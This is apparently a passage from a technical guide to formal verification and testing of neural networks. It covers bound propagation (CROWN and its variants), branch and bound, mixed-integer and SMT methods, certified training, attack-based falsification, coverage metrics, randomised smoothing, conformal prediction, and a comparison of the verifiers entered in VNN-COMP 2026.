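CROWN applies the chord calculation to deep networks. It works backward from the output. At each ReLU layer it replaces the nodes with straight lines, and at each linear layer it substitutes the layer's formula, until only the inputs remain. The result is one linear formula in the inputs. Its maximum over a box is easy to find by setting each input to the upper end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the lower end otherwise.

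An upper limit on the output requires a line above the ReLU for nodes with positive coefficients and a line below it for nodes with negative coefficients. The upper line is always the chord, but the lower line can be any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below the graph.

The lower limit of y shows how much this choice matters. With slopes α1 and α2,

y ≥ α1(x1 + x2) + α2(x1 − x2).

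If both slopes are 1, the right-hand side is 2x1 and the limit is −2. With slopes of ½ it is −1, and with slopes of 0 it is 0, which is the true minimum. α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast and Complete*, finds good slopes by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. It doesn't have to find the best ones, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct limit and the search can stop at any time. (Optimised slopes do nothing for the upper limit of y, which uses only chords and stays at 3.)

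In a deeper network, the slopes in early layers also affect the ranges of later nodes, because CROWN computes the range l to u of each hidden node by treating that node as if it were an output. Better slopes in early layers give narrower ranges later, and narrower ranges give tighter chords. A linear program has to take the ranges as fixed. With the same ranges, the best slopes only match the linear program's limit, but Xu and colleagues improved the ranges as well and obtained tighter limits than the linear program gave with the original ranges.

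Neither method uses all the information from a split. When a verifier assumes x1 + x2 ≤ 0, CROWN sets h1 to zero but still computes its limit over the whole input box, including points where x1 + x2 is positive. This did not affect the proof above, because the worst point in each case satisfied that case's conditions. It would matter if the output were y + x1 and both nodes were inactive. The output would then equal x1, and CROWN's limit would be 1. But the two assumptions, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, add up to 2x1 ≤ 0, so the true limit would be 0.

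Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put the assumptions into the formula. If x1 + x2 is never positive, then subtracting β1(x1 + x2) for any β1 ≥ 0 can only raise the expression, so a limit on the new expression is also a limit on the old one. Doing the same for both nodes gives

x1 ≤ x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2).

With β1 = β2 = ½, the right-hand side is 0. β-CROWN searches for good multipliers the way α-CROWN searches for slopes, and any nonnegative multipliers give a correct bound.

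The multipliers also detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose the network had a third node with input x1 − 0.5. It cannot be active while the first two are inactive, because x1 would have to be at least 0.5 and at most 0. CROWN cannot detect this contradiction and may assign the empty case a high limit that no further splitting can reduce. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such limits alone is incomplete, and their tool solves a linear program when it can make no further progress. With β-CROWN, setting β1 = β2 = t/2 and adding t(x1 − 0.5) for the third node contributes −0.5t in total. As t grows, the limit decreases indefinitely, which shows that the case is empty. Wang and colleagues used this to prove that their method is complete.

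MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* limits that guarantee to networks whose only nonlinear parts are piecewise linear, such as ReLUs. A smooth activation function such as the sigmoid stays curved no matter how many times a verifier splits it.

### Why these methods suit graphics processors

Like training or running a network, CROWN consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors are built for. A verifier can also stack hundreds of open cases and bound them all in one pass. Linear programming solvers proceed in steps that depend on one another, so they gain little from graphics processors.

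Wang and colleagues' results show the effect on a small network that classifies pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An older branch-and-bound method that used linear programming examined 1,021 cases per property on average, took 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN examined 208,018 cases, took 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%. It handled about 200 times as many cases in a twentieth of the time. The older method's figures came from its own developers, and different machines may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

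On a graphics processor, many rough bounds can be more useful than a few precise ones. Computing bounds in limited-precision arithmetic introduces rounding errors, which can matter when a bound only just satisfies the requirement.

### Mixed-integer programming

Another approach describes the whole network exactly and passes it to a general-purpose optimiser. For each unstable ReLU with input range l to u, the description includes a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

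h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2. If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. Since h ≥ z as well, h = z and the node is active. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0. Then h ≥ z requires z ≤ 0, so the node is inactive. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Maximising h1 + h2 gives 2, which proves the property.

The optimiser first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the third and fourth inequalities then gives 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the chord again, so the first limit is 3. The optimiser next tries a = 0 and a = 1 for one node after another. Mixed-integer programming therefore uses the same kind of branch and bound, and its solvers have benefited from decades of general engineering but are not specialised for networks.

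Mixed-integer solving works best on small networks. On the CIFAR-10 network above, the mixed-integer verifier MIPplanet timed out on 68% of the properties. But a mixed-integer solver can also compute good ranges for hidden nodes, which the inequalities and the chords both depend on. Wang and colleagues found that, on some small networks for recognising handwritten digits, it helped to allot 80% of the time budget to computing ranges this way before starting branch and bound.

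PyRAT also implements hybrid zonotopes, which add noise symbols that can only be −1 or 1. This lets one hybrid zonotope represent every combination of active and inactive nodes exactly. Building it takes little computation, but finding its bounds again requires a mixed-integer solver, and Lemesle and colleagues report that the method works only for small networks so far.

### Solvers that repair and learn

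Reluplex, the 2017 method from the first section, comes from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solving, a technique for deciding whether any values satisfy a mixture of logical and arithmetic conditions. Reluplex treats each node's input z and output h as separate variables and adds the negated requirement, here y > 2.5. It then searches for values that satisfy all the linear conditions, leaving out the ReLUs at first.

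The solver might start at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which makes z1 = z2 = 1, with h1 = h2 = 1.3 and therefore y = 2.6. The linear conditions hold, but both ReLUs are violated, because h1 and h2 should be 1. The solver can repair the first node by raising x2 to 0.3, so that z1 = 1.3, but that lowers z2 to 0.7 and widens the gap between z2 and h2. Repairing the second node with x2 = −0.3 breaks the first again. After a set number of repairs to the same node, the solver stops repairing and splits on the node's sign. It ends up with the same three cases as before, and in each one the linear conditions contradict y > 2.5, so it returns "unsat".

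The advantage is that the solver never has to split some nodes. If a ReLU happens to hold in every assignment, or a repair fixes it for good, the solver never treats its two states as separate cases. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, keeps this approach but by default replaces the individual repairs with a search that reduces the total violation across all ReLUs. It also runs bound propagation whenever it enters a new case, so SMT methods and branch and bound are no longer clearly distinct.

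NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adds conflict-driven clause learning, which made modern satisfiability solvers fast. The tool treats "node 1 is active" as a true-or-false variable. When a combination of choices turns out to be impossible, it records the choices responsible as a rule and applies the rule everywhere else in the search. The empty case from the discussion of β-CROWN is an example. After finding that nodes 1 and 2 cannot both be inactive while node 3 is active, the solver records:

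node 1 is active, or node 2 is active, or node 3 is inactive.

This rule holds whatever the states of the network's other nodes, even if there are a hundred of them. Whenever the solver sets nodes 1 and 2 to inactive, it can set node 3 to inactive without calculating anything. Ordinary branch and bound may have to derive the same contradiction again in many branches. Learning such rules would not help with the small network, which has only two nodes.

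### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

A verifier can also divide the input range. Suppose it cuts the range of x1 in the small network at 0. For x1 between −1 and 0, both z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 1, and the new chords give y ≤ 4/3. For x1 between 0 and 1, they give y ≤ 8/3, which is still too high, so the verifier cuts that half at 0.5. The upper bounds on y are now 1.8 for the lower piece and 2.4 for the upper one, which proves the property, again with three cases.

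Input splitting narrows the ranges of all nodes in every layer at once, which is why it works well for networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, and MathWorks enables input splitting for them, with batches of 1,000 cases. PyRAT decides which input to split by estimating how strongly each one influences the property and multiplying that by the width of its range.

Input splitting becomes less effective with each additional input. In an image network, cutting the range of one pixel has little effect, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of pixels cut. A condition on a neuron, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, constrains several inputs together, and in an image network it can constrain thousands. Neuron splitting is therefore the usual choice for images. In its parallel mode, Marabou splits inputs by default only if there are at most ten. CORA, a verifier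 from the Technical University of Munich, combines the two methods by splitting inputs and neurons simultaneously.

Input splitting also has trouble when a true requirement leaves no margin, such as y ≤ 2 for the small network. Any piece that contains the corner (1, 1) and has some width in both directions includes points on both sides of x1 = x2. The second node is unstable there, and its chord raises the limit above 2, to 2 + d/2 for a square piece with side d. More cuts bring the limit closer to 2, but no finite number of cuts makes it exactly 2. Neuron splitting gave exactly 2 using three cases.

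### When a run times out

A run that times out can still give the user a proven limit. Branch and bound has a correct limit for every open case, and the worst of these holds for the whole property. If the run on the small network had stopped after the first split, it would still have proven y ≤ 3. If a tool reports this limit, the user can see how close the proof was to completion.

Tighter bounds are often the easiest remedy, since many tools let users add optimisation steps for the slopes, add constraints that link several nodes, or compute the hidden ranges with a mixed-integer solver. On an adversarially trained digit network that Wang and colleagues tested with 200 images, plain CROWN proved robustness for 1% of the images in about 0.1 seconds each, while PRIMA, which uses joint constraints on several nodes, proved 44.5% in 136 seconds each. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved 70.5%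 in 21 seconds each. No method could have exceeded 76.5%, because for the other 23.5% of the images either an attack had succeeded or the network misclassified the unchanged image. β-CROWN therefore left 6% undecided. A semidefinite relaxation, whose bounds are usually among the tightest available without splitting, proved only 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image, so tighter bounds justify the extra computing time only up to a point.

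Rewriting the network can tighten the bounds as well. Image networks often take the larger of two values, and an older conversion expresses this with three ReLUs:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

The last two terms always add up to b, so PyRAT uses ReLU(a − b) + b, which has only one node to approximate. In contrast, the competition's Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that stable nodes become unstable, which makes the same property harder to prove even though the network still computes the same function.

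Changing the splitting rule can help as much as changing the bounds. On the CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues compared two rules, both with β-CROWN bounds. The simpler rule scores each neuron with a quick estimate of how much splitting it would help. The other takes the few best candidates, computes actual bounds for each, and chooses the one with the best result. The second rule reduced the average number of cases from 509,609 to 208,018 and the time from 226 to 118 seconds. Switching between input and neuron splitting may make a larger difference if the tool is using the wrong one for the network.

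A smaller input set makes more nodes stable and the remaining chords tighter. If x1 and x2 in the small network range only from −½ to ½, the chords give y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 1.5, which proves the property without splitting. But the proof covers only a quarter of the original area. That is acceptable if the original range was wider than the application requires. Otherwise the user has to prove the property on the rest of the area too, which amounts to input splitting by hand, though separate machines can work on the pieces in parallel.

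### Training a network for verifiability

If none of this is enough, the network itself may have to change. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. To make a network robust, training should reduce the worst loss within the allowed distance of each example, but finding that worst loss is as hard as verification. There are two substitutes, one on each side of it:

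loss on an attacked input ≤ true worst loss ≤ loss computed from interval bounds.

Adversarial training uses the left-hand side and produces networks that resist attacks but are very hard to verify. Certified training uses the right-hand side and so rewards weights that keep the interval limits close together.

It seems odd to train with intervals, the loosest bounds available, but tighter ones have consistently given worse results. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work that explains this by the shape of the training problem: with tighter bounds, the loss jumps more as the weights change, and gradient descent copes badly with that. Intervals have the opposite fault of restricting the network too much. Most recent methods therefore mix the two sides. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

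(1 − w) × attack loss + w × interval loss,

where w sets the balance. The mixture is not a correct limit on anything, but it doesn't need to be, because the verifier checks the finished network afterwards.

Even a small weight w on the interval loss is enough. Melis and colleagues, who use a similar mixture, tried values of w from 0.0005 to 0.05 on an image dataset with 200 classes. As they lowered w, ordinary accuracy rose steadily. The share of images with a robustness proof also rose at first, but collapsed once w became too small.

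Konstantin Kaulen, who wrote SuperSimple, used MTL-IBP to train six networks for the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report results from running α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proved that no change within the radius alters the decision. A radius of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

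| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

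The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (about 5%) unsolved. Those tasks alone used nearly 35 days of machine time, even though the networks were trained to be verifiable.

The timeouts also make the certified figures hard to compare, because certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. At radius 2/255, the wide network appears less robust than the normal one, with a certified accuracy of 60.28% against 66.04%. But the verifier reached no answer for another 14.33% of images on the wide network, against 6.58% on the normal one. If the networks were robust on all of those images, the true figures would be 74.61% and 72.62%, and the wide network would be more robust.

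Networks trained to be verifiable are less accurate, and the loss grows with the radius. Melis and colleagues compared certified networks with adversarially trained ones of the same design. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the certified network had a standard accuracy of 79.21%, compared with 88.67% for the adversarially trained one, but its certified accuracy was 65.08% rather than about zero. The figure of about zero comes from a small trial in which the verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. At radius 8/255, standard accuracy was almost 20 percentage points lower for the certified network, at 53.69% compared with 73.55%. On handwritten digits the difference was less than one point, so the loss depends heavily on how difficult the task is.

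Kaulen's network does better than theirs on both measures at radius 2/255, and its standard accuracy is about five percentage points below that of their adversarially trained network. The two groups trained their networks separately, so this gap is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to certified training. Even so, a network that misclassifies one image in six is poorly suited to most products. Certified training is more attractive for networks with few inputs and modest radii, where an engineer may be able to get a proof without losing much accuracy.

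## Testing tools: looking for failures without a proof

A single counterexample is enough to show that a network violates a property, and finding one usually takes far less computation than a proof. Most verifiers therefore search for a counterexample first. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes a search that found violations orders of magnitude faster than the verifiers of its time, leaving proof methods only the instances where it found none.

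Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple, the minimal verifier from the first section, used a plain search to find 1,007 counterexamples in the main track of the 2026 competition, while the best tool found 1,182. SuperSimple was much further behind on proofs, with 544 against 1,982.

### Projected gradient descent

SuperSimple searches with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on neural networks. PGD needs a single number that rises as an input gets closer to breaking the property. *SOCRATES* (2020) derives such a number automatically from the input condition and the negated output condition. For a robustness property, the number can be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class, and the network's decision changes once this difference is positive.

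For the small network, y itself will do. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 1.9, which is false because y can reach 2. Each round of the attack has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient, which shows how y responds to a small change in each input.
2. Move each input by a fixed amount in the direction that raises y.
3. Put any input that has left its permitted range back at the nearest limit. This is the projection.

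If the search starts at (0.2, 0.5), only the first ReLU is active, so y = x1 + x2 = 0.7 and raising either input raises y. With a step of 0.4, the first round reaches (0.6, 0.9), where y = 1.5. The second reaches (1.0, 1.3), and the projection moves this to (1, 1), where y = 2. That is a counterexample. (The search climbs here. The word "descent" comes from the convention of minimising a loss.)

The same search makes no progress from (−0.5, 0.2). Both ReLUs are inactive there, so y and its gradient are both zero, and the search has no direction to follow. This happens in a quarter of the input square. Attack tools therefore restart from several random points. For this network, the chance that ten random starts all get stuck is about one in a million. Larger networks also have local peaks, and restarts can't guarantee that the search finds the highest one.

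### Searching without gradients

SobolBox, the black-box tool from the first section, needs no gradients. It takes its starting points from a Sobol sequence, which fills a space more evenly than random points do. If none of them is a counterexample, it searches the most promising regions with two optimisers. In the first, particle swarm optimisation, a group of candidate points moves toward the best points found so far. The second starts from good candidates and climbs to local peaks. SobolBox then searches around those peaks for violations. *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) describes a closely related tool that chooses its starting points by Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the range of each input evenly.

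Both tools rely on violations lying near the extremes that they find. Three more ReLUs in the small network are enough to defeat that assumption:

s = 30,000·ReLU(x1 − 0.3) − 60,000·ReLU(x1 − 0.3001) + 30,000·ReLU(x1 − 0.3002)

This term is zero almost everywhere, but it spikes to 3 at x1 = 0.3001 and returns to zero by 0.3002. Adding it to y makes the requirement y ≤ 2.5 false. The spike occupies only one ten-thousandth of the range of x1, so a thousand well-spread points would miss it about nine times in ten. It doesn't change y anywhere else, so the optimisers would climb to y = 2 at the edge of the square. SobolBox would then compute a range of 0 to 2 for y and return "unsat". A sound verifier works from the weights, so its bounds have to allow for the spike.

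Weights this large are unusual, and few of SobolBox's answers have been found wrong. In 2026 it returned 355 counterexamples and 204 "unsat" answers, and Ladner and colleagues list two results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. But the organisers can usually recognise a wrong "unsat" only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox returns "unknown" for networks with more than 21,201 inputs, the limit of its Sobol construction.

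### Attack libraries

Engineers who only want to attack a network can use a library of ready-made attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has the largest selection. IBM started it and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI arm, according to IBM Research. Its documentation lists PGD and dozens of other ways to change a network's decision, including black-box attacks. ART also covers attacks that poison training data, steal a model through queries or extract private information from it, and it works with decision trees as well as neural networks.

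Foolbox, by Jonas Rauber and colleagues, is narrower and simpler. The example on its package page runs PGD on a batch of images at eight perturbation sizes in about five lines of code, which suits a class or a first check.

Neither library was very active in 2026. ART's latest release, 1.20.1, dates from July 2025, though pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still showed 27,716 downloads in 30 days, including automated ones. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a security flaw in all versions up to 1.20.1: a component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning jobs, can execute an attacker's code when it loads a malicious model file. Using that component with untrusted model files is therefore unsafe. Foolbox has had no release since version 3.3.4, which PyUp dates to March 2024, and its developers say they test it with PyTorch 1.10.1, from 2021. It may well run with newer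 versions, but a team that depends on it may have to fix problems itself.

### Fuzzing and metamorphic testing

Fuzzers randomly alter existing inputs, run the program on the altered inputs, and keep those that trigger new behaviour to alter again. *TensorFuzz* (2018) brought this method to neural networks. ACT, a current tool from the University of New South Wales, combines fuzzing with verification and alters, runs and checks many inputs in parallel. It entered the 2026 competition.

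A test needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the right answer for a new input is often unknown. Metamorphic testing instead checks whether a network's answers to two related inputs are consistent. For example, a collision-avoidance network should give mirror-image advice when an intruder approaches from the left rather than the right. If the answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Two consistent answers may also both be wrong.

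CEA-List's AIMOS automates such comparisons. The user chooses a transformation, such as a rotation or added noise, and AIMOS generates the transformed inputs and the expected outputs. *CAISAR* (2022) reports a symmetry test on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, which showed a low but noticeable sensitivity to mirroring one input. It is unclear how actively CEA-List still develops AIMOS. Industry has been slow to adopt metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review covering models that process program code, found mostly academic evaluations.

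Like the monotonicity property shown earlier, a metamorphic relation compares two runs of the same network, so an engineer can often write it in VNN-LIB 2.0 and try to prove it with a verifier.

### Does neuron coverage predict faults?

Programmers measure how much of their code a set of tests executes, because a test can't reveal a bug in a line that never runs. Almost every input executes all of a network's code, so *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold (often zero for ReLUs). *DeepXplore* found that all 10,000 test images of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so the measure seemed to leave room for better tests.

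It can also be trivial to satisfy. In the original small network, the single input (0.5, 0) activates both ReLUs, which gives 100% coverage. The output there is 1, so the test passes, even though other inputs violate the requirement y ≤ 1.9. Something similar happens on larger networks. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes an experiment in which 25 random MNIST images, slightly altered, reached full coverage.

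Several groups tested whether higher coverage goes with finding more faults, and the results were poor:

- *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier coverage-based tools found faults because they were searching for adversarial inputs anyway, and that the coverage itself probably contributed little.
- Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided generation of inputs with gradient attacks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison and confirmed that the gradient attacks were more effective.
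- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined seven coverage measures, including neuron coverage, and concluded that they are "not a good indicator of fault detection".

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) defend coverage in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, but they acknowledge the weak correlation and blame it on treating neurons one at a time. Their replacement, NLC, measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons, it averages the absolute values of all m² variances and covariances. In their experiments, NLC did better than the older measures.

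Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when someone adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, though the larger set tests at least as much. Yuan and colleagues had avoided this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Running the 5s first gives 62.5, while running the 10s first gives 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, order alone lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

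Coverage can still help generate varied inputs. In the 2022 replication, retraining on gradient attacks did not fix the defects that coverage-driven methods had found, so the two kinds of search evidently find different weaknesses. But a high coverage figure in a safety report is poor evidence that few faults remain.

### What failure-free random tests show

Random tests do support a precise claim. Suppose someone draws n inputs independently from some distribution and the network fails on none of them. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result:

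(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. That may be low enough for some uses, but at that rate a camera system that makes ten decisions a second would fail about 36 times an hour.

The limit applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the tests, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. The network with the spike would have at least a 74% chance of passing 3,000 random tests. The 0.1% limit would be correct, since the true failure rate is below 0.01%, but anyone who knows that the network fails at x1 = 0.3001 can make it fail every time.

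A network with many inputs can withstand millions of random perturbations and still fail immediately against a chosen one, even if its score has no spike. Suppose the score is the sum of the 8,112 values in a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, and each value can change by up to ε. An attacker can raise every value by ε and move the score by 8,112ε. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 52ε, which is 156 times less.

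### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random tests but gives a guarantee that covers an attacker's choice as well. It replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, whose decision is the class that the network returns most often when random noise is added to the input. A small change to the input barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't easily overturn a clear majority. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the leading class has a probability of at least p > ½, the decision stays the same within a radius of

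r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

Suppose σ is 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the network puts all of 1,000 fresh noisy copies in the class chosen from a few earlier ones. By the 3/n rule, p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, so r = 0.25 × 2.75 ≈ 0.69. This is the straight-line distance over all pixel values together. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, it includes every change of up to 3/255 per value.

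The 95% refers to the noise drawn for the calculation. If p is at least 99.7%, the decision holds for every image within the radius, however someone chose it. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network on its own, as NNV's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* points out. The product must therefore also take a vote over many noisy copies of each image, which multiplies the computing time and adds a small chance of a wrong vote. ART includes an implementation.

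### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not change the network. In its usual form, it turns a model's prediction into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, provided that new data resemble the calibration data. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* notes that adversarial attacks break this guarantee.

Verification tools also use the same statistics to estimate where a network's outputs can fall. The tool draws m inputs from a chosen distribution over the input set, scores each by how far its output lies from a predicted value, and uses one of the highest scores as a limit. If it uses the highest, then with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ, the score of a new input from the same distribution stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − ε. By the same 3/n rule, 3,000 samples give 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence.

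A simple box around the outputs would be very loose for a network with many outputs. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image, can produce about 2.5 million scores for one street scene. NNV therefore trains a small ReLU network to imitate the large one and uses star sets to compute a sound output region for the small network. It then uses conformal prediction only to bound the difference between the two networks, and enlarges the region by that bound. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi and Sasaki, 2025) tests a further refinement on segmentation networks for medical images and road scenes, and reports less conservative results than earlier probabilistic methods.

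Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, ran the conformal mode on three properties of TinyYOLO, a small object detector. Each run used 9,230 calibration samples, took about two minutes and returned "unsat". This result guarantees, with at least 99.9% confidence over the draw of the calibration samples, that a new random input has at least a 99.9% probability of producing an output in the computed region, which contains no violations. Up to one random perturbation in a thousand may still break the property, and an attacker may be able to find one.

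Random testing can also check a single property, and it requires no imitation network. By the same arithmetic, 6,905 random tests without a failure give 99.9% confidence that the property holds for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn the same way. The conformal method's advantage is the output region, which a user can check against further properties and inspect to see how close the outputs come to a violation.

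n2v, the Python successor to NNV, has a conformal mode too. As both tools also produce real proofs, anyone who reads "unsat" in their output needs to know which mode produced it. In a longer analysis, one conformal step is enough to make the whole answer statistical.

### Choosing between a test, a statistical guarantee and a proof

| Method | What a clean result guarantees | For which inputs |
|---|---|---|
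| PGD, SobolBox, fuzzing | The tool found no failure | Only the inputs it tried |
| n random tests | A failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence | Random inputs from the same distribution |
| Conformal prediction | The property holds with a chosen probability and confidence | Random inputs from the same distribution |
| Randomised smoothing | The smoothed classifier's decision stays the same, with a chosen confidence | Every input within the radius |
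| Proof | The property holds, provided the verifier is right | Every input in the set |

An attack is worth running before a verifier on any network, because it takes minutes and a counterexample disproves the property. An attack may be enough for a team debugging its own model if failures would do little harm.

If the attack finds nothing, the next step depends on where the inputs come from and how much harm a failure would do. When sensor noise or ordinary variation causes the failures, and the application can tolerate them at a known rate, random tests or conformal prediction give a usable figure for that rate in networks of almost any size. Anyone who accepts that figure must also accept the sampling distribution, so the engineer should document the distribution and justify it with field data.

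A failure rate under random inputs is the wrong measure when someone may choose the inputs deliberately or a single failure could injure people. A sceptical reviewer will want a proof, or smoothing if the product can run the network many times per decision. Proofs are realistic for control networks with a handful of inputs and for many image classifiers at small radii. It is still worth trying to verify larger networks before settling for statistics, since the 2026 competition's benchmarks for ordinary verifiers include a YOLO object detector. If the attempt fails and the consequences of a failure would be serious, the engineer can prove a narrower property, train a smaller network for the critical decision, or put a conventional safety check around the unverified network.

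## Choosing a verifier: what the tools do and how they compare

There are at least ten verifiers, nearly all from universities. Many combine the same methods, so they differ in practice mostly in which networks they can read, what else they need to run, and who maintains them. In the table, GPU means a graphics processor and CPU an ordinary processor. Gurobi is a commercial optimiser and MATLAB a commercial programming environment.

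| Tool | Maker | Method | Networks | Needs | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and partners | CROWN bounds with branch and bound | Most kinds, including transformers and recurrent networks | GPU or CPU; Gurobi for some problems | Engineers with large or unusual networks |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | Several kinds of bounds, branch and bound, mixed-integer programming | Solved instances in every 2026 benchmark | GPU, Gurobi | Researchers, or anyone wanting a second opinion |
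| PyRAT | CEA-List | Zonotopes with branch and bound | Convolutional, recurrent, transformers | CPU or GPU | Properties that compare several inputs or networks |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | Clause learning with bound propagation | Convolutional, residual, small transformers | GPU, Gurobi | Users who don't want to tune settings |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | Star sets | Also recurrent, graph and video networks | Mostly CPU; MATLAB | Control engineers who already use MATLAB |
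| n2v | Vanderbilt University | Star sets and zonotopes | Convolutional, small transformers | CPU or GPU | Python users who want NNV's methods |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | Zonotopes, splitting inputs and neurons together | Fully connected and convolutional | GPU, MATLAB | Controllers in a feedback loop |
| Marabou | Hebrew University, Stanford and others | SMT-style search | Piecewise linear layers and some smooth ones | CPU | Teaching, and users of Vehicle |
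| nnenum | Stony Brook University | Star sets | ReLU networks, including convolutional ones | CPU | Small ReLU networks |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | An attack, then CROWN bounds without splitting | Many kinds, with mixed success | CPU or GPU | Students, and a first try at any problem |

NNV covers the widest range of questions. Tumlin and colleagues describe extensions for video, three-dimensional scans and graph neural networks, which take a set of linked items as input. NNV can also keep the input fixed and let the weights vary, which is useful when hardware may store the weights imprecisely. Another extension checks fairness, for instance whether changing only a protected attribute such as sex would change a decision.

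An entry in the latest competition is a reasonable sign that somebody still maintains a tool. Nine people at the University of Illinois worked on α,β-CROWN's 2026 entry, while SuperSimple has one author. Marabou entered neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition, though people still teach with it and build on it. NeuralSAT took second place in 2024, according to George Mason University's *George Mason’s ROARS lab retains its ranking as a leader in AI* (2025). But the 2026 competition report lists the same snapshot of its code as the 2025 report, so either the public version had not changed in a year or nobody updated the entry. nnenum's last two entries are in two different students' copies of the code, so a newcomer has to find the right one.

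### How the 2026 competition worked

VNN-COMP 2026 is the broadest direct comparison of these tools. The organisers ran all 13 entries themselves on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each team chose one of three machines. One had 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two had fewer processors and a GPU. Ten entries used a GPU machine with 32 virtual processors and 24 GB of graphics memory.

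The main ("regular") track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. A benchmark entered this track if at least half of the participants voted for it. The other six benchmarks, with 245 instances, formed the extended track. The people who proposed a benchmark set its time limits, and tool developers chose the settings for their own tools.

Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then converted each tool's total on a benchmark to a percentage of the highest total any tool reached on it, counting negative totals as zero. Every benchmark therefore had the same weight, so each of the 12 instances in cersyve, a benchmark on safe control, was worth 8.3 points in the final score, while each of the 1,080 in safeNLP was worth 0.09.

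Tools received no extra points for finishing well within the time limit. On one ACAS Xu instance, PyRAT took about 2 seconds, Vibecheck 5, nnenum 39, NNV 65 and ACT 99, and all five received 10 points. That difference in speed would matter a lot to a user with thousands of properties to check.

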